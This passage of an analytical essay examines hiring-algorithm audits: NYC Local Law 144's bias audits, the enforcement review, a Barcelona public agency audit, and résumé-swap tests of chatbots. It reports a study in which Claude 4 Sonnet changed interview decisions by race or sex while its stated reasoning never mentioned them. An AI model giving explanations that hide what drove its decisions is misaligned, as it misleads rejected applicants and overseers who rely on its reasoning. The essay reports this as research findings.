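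The rule's second example, a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", has that problem. Because the tool scores applicants rather than selecting them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median for the whole sample. The rate is 44.7% for women and 54.3% for men, a ratio of 0.82. Among the intersectional groups, it is 25% for Asian women and 75% for Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. But the sample includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median.

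The median is a poor proxy for an employer's actual cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, the ratio among those selected for interview is 0.11, but the audit does not show this. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued more generally in *Local Law 144* that the above-median rate, like the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules, misses differences elsewhere in the distribution and so cannot reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits and would have to perform the calculation they criticised.

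Local Law 144 lets employers keep using a tool whatever its audit results, so an employer that published the 0.33 could go on using the culture-fit score the next day. The department's FAQ confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results, and refers employers to the separate laws against discrimination. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, because the statute takes its categories from a form on which employers report their workforce to the EEOC. Age is a serious omission, given its effect on the language models that Bone and colleagues tested. Auditors may test for more than the minimum, but hardly any published audit does.

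### Other employers' data, and invented data

Normally the auditor must use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. These records may come from several employers, which need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data across employers can hide adverse impact at one of them. Suppose a company's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.40. The vendor adds the records of other clients, whose tools selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% and 47%, and the company can publish a ratio of 0.94. Bommasani and colleagues' own pooled figures hid adverse impact in a similar way. They point out that the city's example also appears to merge positions and employers. They recommend measuring each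 position separately, but acknowledge that this may contradict the city's guidance.

When there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance, and it requires only an explanation of where the test data came from and why the auditor needed them. It forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, for example from their names. This avoids one source of error, but if applicants skip the demographic questions, the employer's audit may have to rely on test data rather than data from real applicants.

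### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues examined what a jobseeker could find on employers' websites. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

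The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send by email. The sample also overrepresented companies that hire Cornell graduates. Even so, trained searchers mostly failed to find anything, and they described the search as frustrating. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Some of the notices they collected were statements that the company did not use such tools.

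The 95% of these employers without a published audit have not necessarily broken the law. An employer may use no screening tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool does not outweigh its other criteria. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted its audit somewhere hard to find, have completed an audit without publishing it, or never have heard of the law. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

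The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law doesn't apply to it. A regulator could ask to see how the employer uses the score, but applicants and researchers cannot.

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports between them, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.80. Either the tools in use in New York rarely produce such ratios, or employers with bad results tend not to publish. Wright and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, with some evidence. For a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Auditors told them that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students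 began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They counted each combination of tool and position as one audit, which gave them 116 audits in 44 reports, from 31 organisations and 11 auditing firms. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

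In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This is a share of audits, so it is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that nine of 386 individual ratios, or 2.3%, fell below that level. A full audit in the format of the city's example has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. Some of the low ratios will be noise from small groups, like the 17 women in the city's example. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

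Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the rest. The rule tells auditors to report how many such people there are and then leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a audit has x applicants of unknown race, and a group has n known applicants of whom s passed, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

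s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and failed, and the upper figure assumes that they all belong to it and passed. In the city's example, 250 people are of unknown sex or race, so the formula gives Black applicants a selection rate between 170/640 = 27% and 420/640 = 66%. With the white rate unchanged, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84.

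Across the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and failed. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the unknown applicants will not all belong to one group, and when they divided them among the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. This figure is more believable but still a worst case, because it assumes that every unknown member of the group failed. On the same assumption, the ratio for Black applicants in the department's example audit could be as low as 0.77, so even that audit does not establish that its imaginary tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

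Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group about the same result, so the audit would show little disparity even if the tool treated groups of real applicants very differently. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Many of the audits were hard to interpret even when the data were real. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of them. In 86%, they could not identify the date on which the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as required. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses.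 Pooling data this way may be lawful, but readers can't tell how much of any report describes the company that posted it. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool.

Some vendors and auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Since the law sets no standard for passing, the firm's verdicts depend on a standard it chose itself.

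### The Comptroller's test calls

The department relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its FAQ asks a complainant for the name and type of the tool, any notice she received and an explanation of the suspected violation. A jobseeker whose employer never told her about the tool has the best grounds for complaint, but she will struggle to identify it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit (report 2024-N-6) that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had phoned 311, the city's information and complaints line, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that 311 told one caller to submit her complaint to the employer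 she was complaining about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, several of which may involve the same company. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The comparison suggests that the department's review was not very thorough. The department did not use its internal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

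I think how the department picked the 32 companies matters more than the number of violations. All of them came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the review excluded companies that had published nothing.

In its reply, the department argued there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, closer reviews of published audits with help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller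 had identified.

The first part of this reply is weak, because a department that waits for complaints, on a telephone line that lost three-quarters of the test calls, would have little evidence of non-compliance however common it was. The argument about resources is more reasonable, since checking whether an unaudited employer is covered means examining how it actually makes decisions. But if the department relies on complaints for that reason, it needs to know why they are so rare, and it declined to find out.

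Some secondary accounts report that the city issued its first fines under the law and changed the rules in 2026. The city's websites do not support the claim about the rules. In July 2026 its rule-making site, under *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the rule that took effect on 5 July 2023, and in August the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still presented the same statute, rule and FAQ. Neither site mentions fines, but neither is a register of penalties, so it is unclear whether the department has fined anyone. Enforcement may soon get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells companies to expect more aggressive action across the department's work under Commissioner Sam Levine, backed by more money and staff.

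### Useful data, or a reward for silence?

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but defend it as a first step. It created a market for auditors and made figures public that nobody outside the companies had seen before. They think its best chance of changing the industry is to force employers to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. There are signs of this. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, and Dayforce's software, as noted earlier, hides its grades for candidates who live there. The law requires no audit of human recruiters, so nobody knows whether people treat those candidates more fairly than the software would.

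The case against the law is that it gives employers with bad audit results a reason not to publish them. If an employer publishes a ratio of 0.70, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence of disparate impact. If the employer withholds it, it risks a modest daily penalty from a department that rarely checks, and it can still argue that its recruiters never gave the score the greatest weight. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear from publishing and gains some good publicity. The EEOC's plan to withdraw the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule may reduce the fear of federal action, but private plaintiffs could still use the figures.

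The critics seem to have the stronger case where applicants are concerned. The published audits come disproportionately from employers that were comfortable with disclosure, so they cannot show how the tools treat New Yorkers in general, and a jobseeker who finds no audit learns nothing about the employer. The defence is more persuasive about what other legislators can learn. They know from the published reports that a median hides what happens at the cutoff, that auditors will use random numbers if the rules allow it, and that missing demographic data can make the result unreliable.

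Wright and colleagues would require an audit for any tool that turns jobseekers' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using the tool. Together these changes would solve most of the null-compliance problem, because using a covered tool without a registered audit would itself be a violation, although a regulator would still have to discover that the employer was using it. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This proposal is harder to support, because the perfect predictor in the previous section had a ratio of 0.50 and would be illegal under a floor of 0.80 unless the employer could defend it by showing that the score was valid.

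## An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency

New York's bias audits cover the output of one tool. In August 2026 Gemma Galdón-Clavell of Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, published *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa. Barcelona Activa is the city's economic development agency and finds candidates for local employers free of charge. The audit was part of FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in hiring software. *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, the project's entry on the EU research portal CORDIS, lists Eticas as a consortium member.

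The auditors analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for 20 jobs appears in 20 records.

### How the agency fills a vacancy

The process has seven stages. The agency receives a vacancy from an employer and assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, then uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue finds the matching profiles and ranks them, which is the only part of the process the software controls. The analyst reads the profiles and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews people from the shortlist and makes the final choice.

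The auditors had data on each candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education, on each vacancy's sector, salary and hours, and on how far each candidate got in the process. They had no data on skills or work experience. Neither they nor the agency could see TalentClue's matching logic. Nobody had recorded the analysts' search terms, which candidates a search had left out, or why an analyst had passed someone over.

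TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. The agency, Barcelona Activa, states on its web page *Access to job offers* that it does not handle vacancies with age or gender criteria unless a subsidy requires them, for example for people under 30. That may well be true, but the auditors could not check because nobody logged which filters the analysts used.

### Near parity in hiring, gaps in shortlisting

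Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the auditors found no statistically significant difference. The shortlisting figures look different when split by job type or age.

| Records compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
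| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

This table includes three of the audit's five main disparities: mid-salary jobs, full-time jobs and women aged 46–55. The rates in the last row give 0.78, a trivial difference from the reported ratio. The auditors write that the gender gap widens with age, but the ratio falls from 0.94 in the youngest group to 0.87, rises to 0.93, and then falls to 0.77.

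The fourth disparity concerns pay. Women's profiles matched vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492, against €17,639 for men, a gap of €1,147 (6.5%). The gap favours men in 15 of 20 sectors and is statistically significant in 12. These are advertised salaries, not earnings, so the gap is not directly comparable with the city's overall gender wage gap of 15.7%, reported in Barcelona City Council's *Snapshot of women’s situation in the labour market in Barcelona* (2025).

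The fifth finding is that the data contain nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. This is the weakest of the five as evidence of discrimination. A public agency probably considered at least one person of that age for a job in five years, and the auditors acknowledge that someone may have removed older people from the dataset while cleaning it. If so, the gap is in the agency's records, which do not show how older candidates fared.

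Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The auditors report that 24% of records lack gender information, which would leave about 378,000 with it, but they also report more than 240,000 records each for men and women. They report that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU were forwarded to employers, but a rate that low requires at least 1,300 records. The shortlisting rate they give for all men, 11.89%, is higher than the men's rate in any of the salary bands. The bands must therefore leave out many records, presumably those for vacancies with no salary attached, and the 0.786 covers only part of the agency's mid-salary work.

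### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose an agency considers 100 men and 100 women for both full-time and part-time jobs, and shortlists 50 men and 50 women. The men get 40 full-time places and 10 part-time ones, while the women get 30 and 20. The ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's is 1.0 overall, but 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for full-time jobs. The women's ten extra part-time places offset their ten fewer full-time places in the total, so the overall ratio does not show the disadvantage to women who need a full-time wage.

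Pooling stages can have the same effect. If an agency shortlists 120 of 1,000 men and 90 of 1,000 women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.75, but if employers then hire 12 people from each group, the final ratio is 1.0. The employers may have favoured women, or the analysts may have held women to a higher standard, so that the 90 shortlisted women were stronger on average than the 120 men. In the second case, the unfair shortlist would have produced the equal hiring figures, and an auditor who looked only at hires would mistake them for proof of fairness.

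Barcelona's hiring figures are too limited to show which of these happened, or even whether hiring was equal. The audit gives neither the number of people hired nor a p-value. A fall from 51.5% to 49.8% would become significant at about 3,300 hires, so there were presumably fewer. With 1,000 hires, the test would detect a difference only if the ratio fell below about 0.88. The agency also did not systematically collect results from employers, so the count of hires depends on which employers reported back. This seems to have changed, as the agency's current rules for employers, Barcelona Activa's *Protocolo para la gestión de las ofertas*, require them to report the outcome and allow a three-month suspension for those that don't.

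*Applied and Filtered* presents the contrast between the hiring and shortlisting figures as evidence of what an audit of a model's output misses. But the share of women among people hired also depends on the analysts and employers, so it is not a model's output. A test of TalentClue alone would compare the people its searches returned with those they left out. An audit under New York City's bias-audit law would also examine the tool's selections rather than hires. The contrast shows the danger of pooling, which applies equally to a test of the model.

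The sector figures provide better evidence for auditing the whole process. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, a shortlisting ratio of 0.46, which is far lower than any in the table. Women's share also fell significantly in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics, and rose in healthcare. A test of who appeared in the search results would have missed these changes because they occurred later.

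### Preferences, sectors and employers

The auditors argue that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts, not candidates, decide who is matched to which vacancy. This is partly right. The 0.758 ratio compares women and men already matched to full-time vacancies, so it would not fall merely because fewer women looked for full-time work.

However, candidates can turn down a vacancy after they are matched. Barcelona Activa says it sends the offer to matching candidates and that anyone who rejects it is "discarded" from that selection process. People can also sign up for some advertised vacancies themselves. Under the current protocol, staff check that candidates are interested and available before sending their CVs. These descriptions date from after the audited period, but if the agency worked in a similar way earlier, some of the women missing from full-time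 shortlists may have declined. Parity in part-time jobs and a shortfall in full-time ones would also appear if analysts assumed that women with children wanted shorter hours. The records do not distinguish between the two explanations. Elsewhere the auditors accept that they cannot separate the causes, which is the more defensible position.

Differences between sectors could also produce a gap even if each sector treated men and women equally. Suppose one sector shortlists 13% of candidates and another 7%, in each case regardless of sex. If 800 of 1,000 men are in the first sector and 700 of 1,000 women are in the second, the agency shortlists 118 men and 88 women, a ratio of 0.75. The auditors broke down shortlisting by sector and by working hours, but not by both at once. In 15 of the 20 sectors, women's share did not change significantly between matching and shortlisting, so sector probably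 explains much of the full-time gap, although it cannot explain what happened within real estate and architecture.

Employers influence the shortlist too, because analysts search for what employers request. The agency shortlisted candidates with degrees or other higher qualifications 40–42% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up 58–62% of several of the more educated groups, but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. An employer's reluctance to take overqualified applicants would therefore reduce women's chances even if nobody considered their sex. This could be indirect discrimination if the employer had no good reason for it.

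Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, had the information that the Barcelona auditors lacked. They examined a job recommendation system that was built with the French public employment service but was not in use there. Among men and women with broadly comparable profiles, the top job recommended to women paid about 1.6% less and involved two fewer hours a week. After the researchers adjusted for qualification level and each person's preferred wage, occupation, hours and location, the gaps shrank to about 0.4% and 0.4 hours. They describe 17% of the wage gap as unexplained, but they calculated this by dividing the adjusted gap by the 2.3% gap among all jobseekers. As a share of the 1.6% gap in the comparable group, the unexplained part is about a quarter.

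Even the part of the gap that these factors explain may reflect unfairness, since a woman who expects low offers may ask for a lower wage. The recommendations also fitted women's own search criteria slightly less well than men's, which is hard to attribute to women's preferences. The French percentages don't carry over to Barcelona, but they suggest that better data could shrink gaps like those in the audit considerably without eliminating them.

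### Fifty chances to find something

The Barcelona auditors made at least 49 comparisons between men and women: 20 by sector for salary, 20 by sector for shortlisting, three by salary band, two by contract type and four by age group. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three significant results. The auditors report no correction for multiple comparisons.

The main results would remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. The strictest common correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.001. The auditors report p-values below that for both mid-salary and full-time jobs. They also found 12 significant salary gaps across 20 sectors, far more than the one we would expect by chance. The result for women aged 46–55 is less certain, because it is the largest of four age gaps and the auditors report no p-value for it.

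A more serious problem is that the tests treat half a million records as if they were half a million people. If the mid-salary comparison rests on 50,000 records for each sex, the z-score is 11.5, far above the 3.3 needed after correction. But if each person accounted for 20 of those records and always got the same result, the real sample would be a twentieth of the size and the z-score would fall to 2.6. Nobody's results are that uniform, so the true z-score lies between the two. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the two main shortlisting gaps, but the published p-values are too low.

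The audit's most striking finding, that the agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at 0.295 times the rate for men, comes from only 285 records. The agency shortlisted ten of these candidates and would have shortlisted 34 at the men's rate. The auditors rightly call this finding indicative. They add that the agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but this means little because it forwarded only 0.518% of Spanish candidates. At that rate, it would forward no one from a group of 285 about 23% of the time.

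The figures also combine data from five years in which the process changed. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If the numbers of men and women were similar, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The pooled ratios may therefore overstate the disparity in 2022.

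### The algorithm or the agency?

The audit cannot show that TalentClue caused the gaps. The auditors warn that systems trained on past hiring reproduce old biases "by design", but they did not know whether TalentClue was trained this way. The shortlisting gaps arose when an analyst chose candidates by hand. TalentClue could still have contributed by ranking men higher in the results, if analysts read from the top and stopped when they had enough names.

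On this evidence, the agency's decisions deserve more criticism than the algorithm. The agency chose a platform whose workings it could not inspect, and it let each analyst search for and select candidates without written criteria or records. It would be responsible for those decisions even if every gap had a legitimate explanation, because it had no way to check.

Records from the Danish job portal Jobindex allow a comparison that nobody can make in Barcelona, between an algorithm's recommendations and recruiters' choices from them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) used the portal's logs of which candidates the algorithm recommended and which ones recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, women appeared among the top recommendations at 0.71 times the rate of men, relative to the CVs available. Among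 the recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted, the figure was 0.79, so the algorithm's list was more skewed than the recruiters' choices from it. Kaya works for Jobindex and had access that outside auditors rarely get, but the logs do not show who was hired, and the ratios do not adjust for how well each candidate suited the job.

### What auditors of a whole process need

An auditor needs a code for each person that stays the same across vacancies, so that she can count people as well as records. She also needs the search terms and filters, the ranked results, the employer's decision, and enough information about everyone in the database to see whom the search left out. To judge whether a gap is justified, she needs candidates' skills and experience, the hours and pay they want, the employer's requirements, and a recorded reason whenever a candidate drops out. The vendor has to supply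 the matching rules and its own test results, or at least let the auditor run searches with profiles that differ only in sex or age. A public agency can demand all this before it signs a contract, as *Applied and Filtered* recommends, but will find it much harder to get afterwards.

Data on sex, age and ethnicity is the hardest to obtain. Jobindex stopped asking new jobseekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not consider it, and Kaya and Bogers then had to infer it from first names to check whether recruiters were treating women fairly. Hiding such data from recruiters while keeping it for auditors would serve both purposes. FINDHR has developed a protocol that uses sensitive data provided by jobseekers to monitor hiring tools while they are in use. According to a conference report by the women's rights network WIDE+ (2025), the protocol relies on multiparty computation,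 a cryptographic method that lets several organisations calculate a joint result without sharing their data, and is meant to comply with EU data protection law.

The auditors also want agencies to monitor outcomes continuously, with support from independent evaluators. Eticas could benefit from selling that support, but there is a good argument for continuous monitoring: the gap narrowed between 2017 and 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other. The software also changes. Barcelona City Council (2025) announced that the agency had launched a new employment website with an AI-based assistant that suggests jobs based on users' skills and interests. The audit doesn't cover this assistant, because its data end two and a half years before the launch.

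## Screening tools that pass a bias test but measure the job badly

The auditors in Barcelona could not tell whether women missed shortlists because of their sex or because their experience and preferences differed from men's. A résumé-swap test avoids this problem. The tester makes copies of one résumé that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and submits them to the same tool for the same job. The qualifications are identical, so any systematic difference in scores must come from the signal. Yashwant and colleagues trace the method to a 2004 experiment on human recruiters, in which employers called back applicants with distinctively white-sounding names more often than identical applicants with distinctively Black-sounding ones.

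Their own version changes one characteristic at a time. It includes candidates who don't fit the job, because a tool can also discriminate by promoting unqualified people from a favoured group. They warn that if a language model writes the résumés, it may change the apparent qualifications along with the signal, making the copies no longer comparable. To reduce this risk, they have the model write a neutral résumé first and add the signal in a separate step. However, testing one characteristic at a time cannot reveal a penalty that falls only on people with a combination of characteristics, such as older women.

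The main weakness of a swap test is that real groups of applicants differ in more than their names. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and selects half of everyone else. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men have such a gap, the tool selects 35% of the women and 45% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.78. A swap test would not detect this difference, because a woman's résumé still has the same gap when it carries a man's name. A postcode or university can also be a proxy, a neutral detail that correlates with group membership. Whether the employer may reject people for career gaps depends on whether the job needs unbroken experience, which a swap test does not measure.

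### A lottery has a perfect impact ratio

A tool that doesn't evaluate anyone can pass these tests easily. In the earlier pool of 200 applicants, 60 of the 100 people in group A are qualified, as are 30 of the 100 in group B. An employer who draws 90 names at random can expect to pick 45 from each group, an impact ratio of 1.0, though any single draw will differ a little by chance.

The lottery also does well on other metrics. Every applicant has a 45% chance of selection, so the expected true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.45 in both groups. Only precision differs, at 0.60 in A and 0.30 in B, because a random draw reproduces each group's base rate. On average, about 40 of the 90 places go to qualified people, yet an employer that relied on the four-fifths rule alone would prefer the lottery to the perfect predictor, whose selection-rate ratio is 0.50.

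A tool that gives everyone the same score is just as useless, and in a swap test it shows no difference at all.

### Eight chatbots and three résumés

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) calls this problem the "illusion of neutrality" and looks for it in eight AI platforms: ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and LeChat. None is a dedicated hiring product. Webster used the free services available in mid-2025, as a hiring manager might. Five platforms offered both a fast version and a slower one that reasons for longer, making 13 variants in all.

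Webster wrote three fictitious résumés. The first was for a highly qualified candidate for director of finance at PepsiCo's snacks division, and the second was for a fairly well-qualified HR manager. The third was for an underqualified candidate, a bank team manager with a graphic design degree who was applying to be senior vice president in American Express's fraud division. Three recruitment professionals gave them average scores of 76, 55 and 33.

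For the bias experiment, Webster put Black, Hispanic and white men's and women's names on each résumé and asked each variant to act as an experienced recruiter and score it from 1 to 100. Webster submitted each named résumé three times, always in a new chat, and submitted a version without a name six times as a baseline.

The results showed no consistent direction of bias. Claude tended to score a résumé higher when it had a name, whichever group the name suggested. The fast version of Gemini scored the fraud résumé between 8 and 24 points lower when it had a name. It scored the HR résumé 15 points lower for white men and 3 to 6 points lower for everyone else. The slower version of Gemini scored the HR résumé 6 points lower for Black men, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

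Webster mainly compares named résumés with nameless ones, but real applicants nearly always have names, so the difference between groups is what matters to them. On the fraud résumé, the fast Gemini model scored white women about 15 points above Hispanic women, which could easily decide who gets an interview. However, each group's average comes from only nine or twelve ratings, depending on whether the study used the 18 names mentioned in the method section or the 24 listed in the appendix.

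The competence experiment had two parts. In the first, Webster submitted each nameless résumé for all three jobs and calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on whether the résumé matched the job. In the second, Webster submitted two restaurant workers' résumés for the finance director post. Both were equally irrelevant, but one was well written and the other was full of financial vocabulary. The vocabulary came from experiences such as overhearing customers discuss working capital. The table gives results for six of the 13 variants.

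| Variant | Nameless score: finance, HR, fraud | Effect of adding a name (points) | Variation explained by job match | Restaurant résumé: plain, with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast | 91.8, 83.3, 65.8 | −5.3 to +1.6 | 79% | 10, 10 |
| Gemini, slow | 94.5, 77.0, 33.3 | −11.6 to +2.0 | 71% | 10, 15 |
| Gemini, fast | 92.3, 84.0, 62.5 | −23.8 to +1.4 | 52% | 10, 10 |
| Claude, fast | 79.8, 80.5, 71.8 | −1.1 to +6.2 | 38% | 10, 30 |
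| LeChat, slow | 92.0, 82.8, 88.8 | −6.3 to +4.3 | 7% | 10, 89.5 |
| Grok, fast | 92.0, 92.0, 92.0 | −4.8 to 0 | 0% | 15, 92 |

Grok is Webster's best example. Changing the name made no difference to its scores for the finance and HR résumés, so it would pass a swap test on those two. But it gave the same score of 92 to a strong candidate, a moderate one and a weak one. It also gave 92 to the restaurant worker who had overheard talk of working capital, and described that applicant as "a strong candidate worthy of an interview". ChatGPT gave the same résumé 9 or 10.

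Grok's scores were stable but uninformative. Its typical error on repeated ratings was 3.6 points, smaller than for eight of the other 12 variants. Webster calls the scores unstable because their test-retest reliability was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is misleading, because the statistic compares the variation between résumés with the variation between repeated ratings, and it falls towards zero when a tool gives nearly every résumé the same score.

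The job-match test is also flawed, because it counts the fraud résumé as a match for the fraud job, although the recruiters thought its owner badly underqualified. A tool that agreed with them would give the résumé a low score and so look worse at recognising matches. The slow Gemini gave it 33.3, almost exactly the recruiters' average. The appendix also reports an average gap of 36.6 points between matched and mismatched résumés for the slow LeChat, which is too large to explain only 7% of the variation on a 100-point scale. The keyword test is more convincing, because no sensible recruiter would interview either restaurant worker for that post.

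Keywords did not distort the fast Gemini's assessments, but it had the largest name effects of any variant. An employer therefore needs to test both for bias and for whether the tool can tell relevant experience from irrelevant, as Webster recommends. Passing both tests would still not show that a tool can choose between two plausible finance directors. That is much harder than rejecting a waiter who applies for the job, and these experiments do not test it.

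### Bias that appears once the prompt names a company

A swap test can also mislead if its prompts are simpler than the ones employers use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with earlier findings that language models largely stop discriminating by name when the prompt tells them not to. They changed the names on 111 real information-technology résumés, added one of four instructions not to discriminate, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Under a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero, consistent with the earlier findings.

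They then kept the instructions against bias but added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared between the interview rates of Black and white candidates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an openly available model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

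Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Averaged over the four instructions against bias, the largest gap was 12 percentage points, though some combinations of model, company details and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. The gaps by sex were generally smaller than those by race. A 12-point gap is more serious when the employer is more selective. Interview rates of 52% and 40% give an impact ratio of 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold, while 92% and 80% give 0.87. The 2004 experiment on recruiters found a gap in the opposite direction, but US law forbids employers to prefer applicants by race or sex in either direction.

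Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing it left them about the same. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that rewrites a prompt after testing it can't assume that the result still holds.

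The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A rejected applicant who obtained such an explanation would see no sign of bias in it. Removing names would not have removed the bias either. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college alumni network, the models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

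The remedy they tested changes the model's internal calculations and leaves the prompt alone. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction u along which the model seems to represent race. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

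v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

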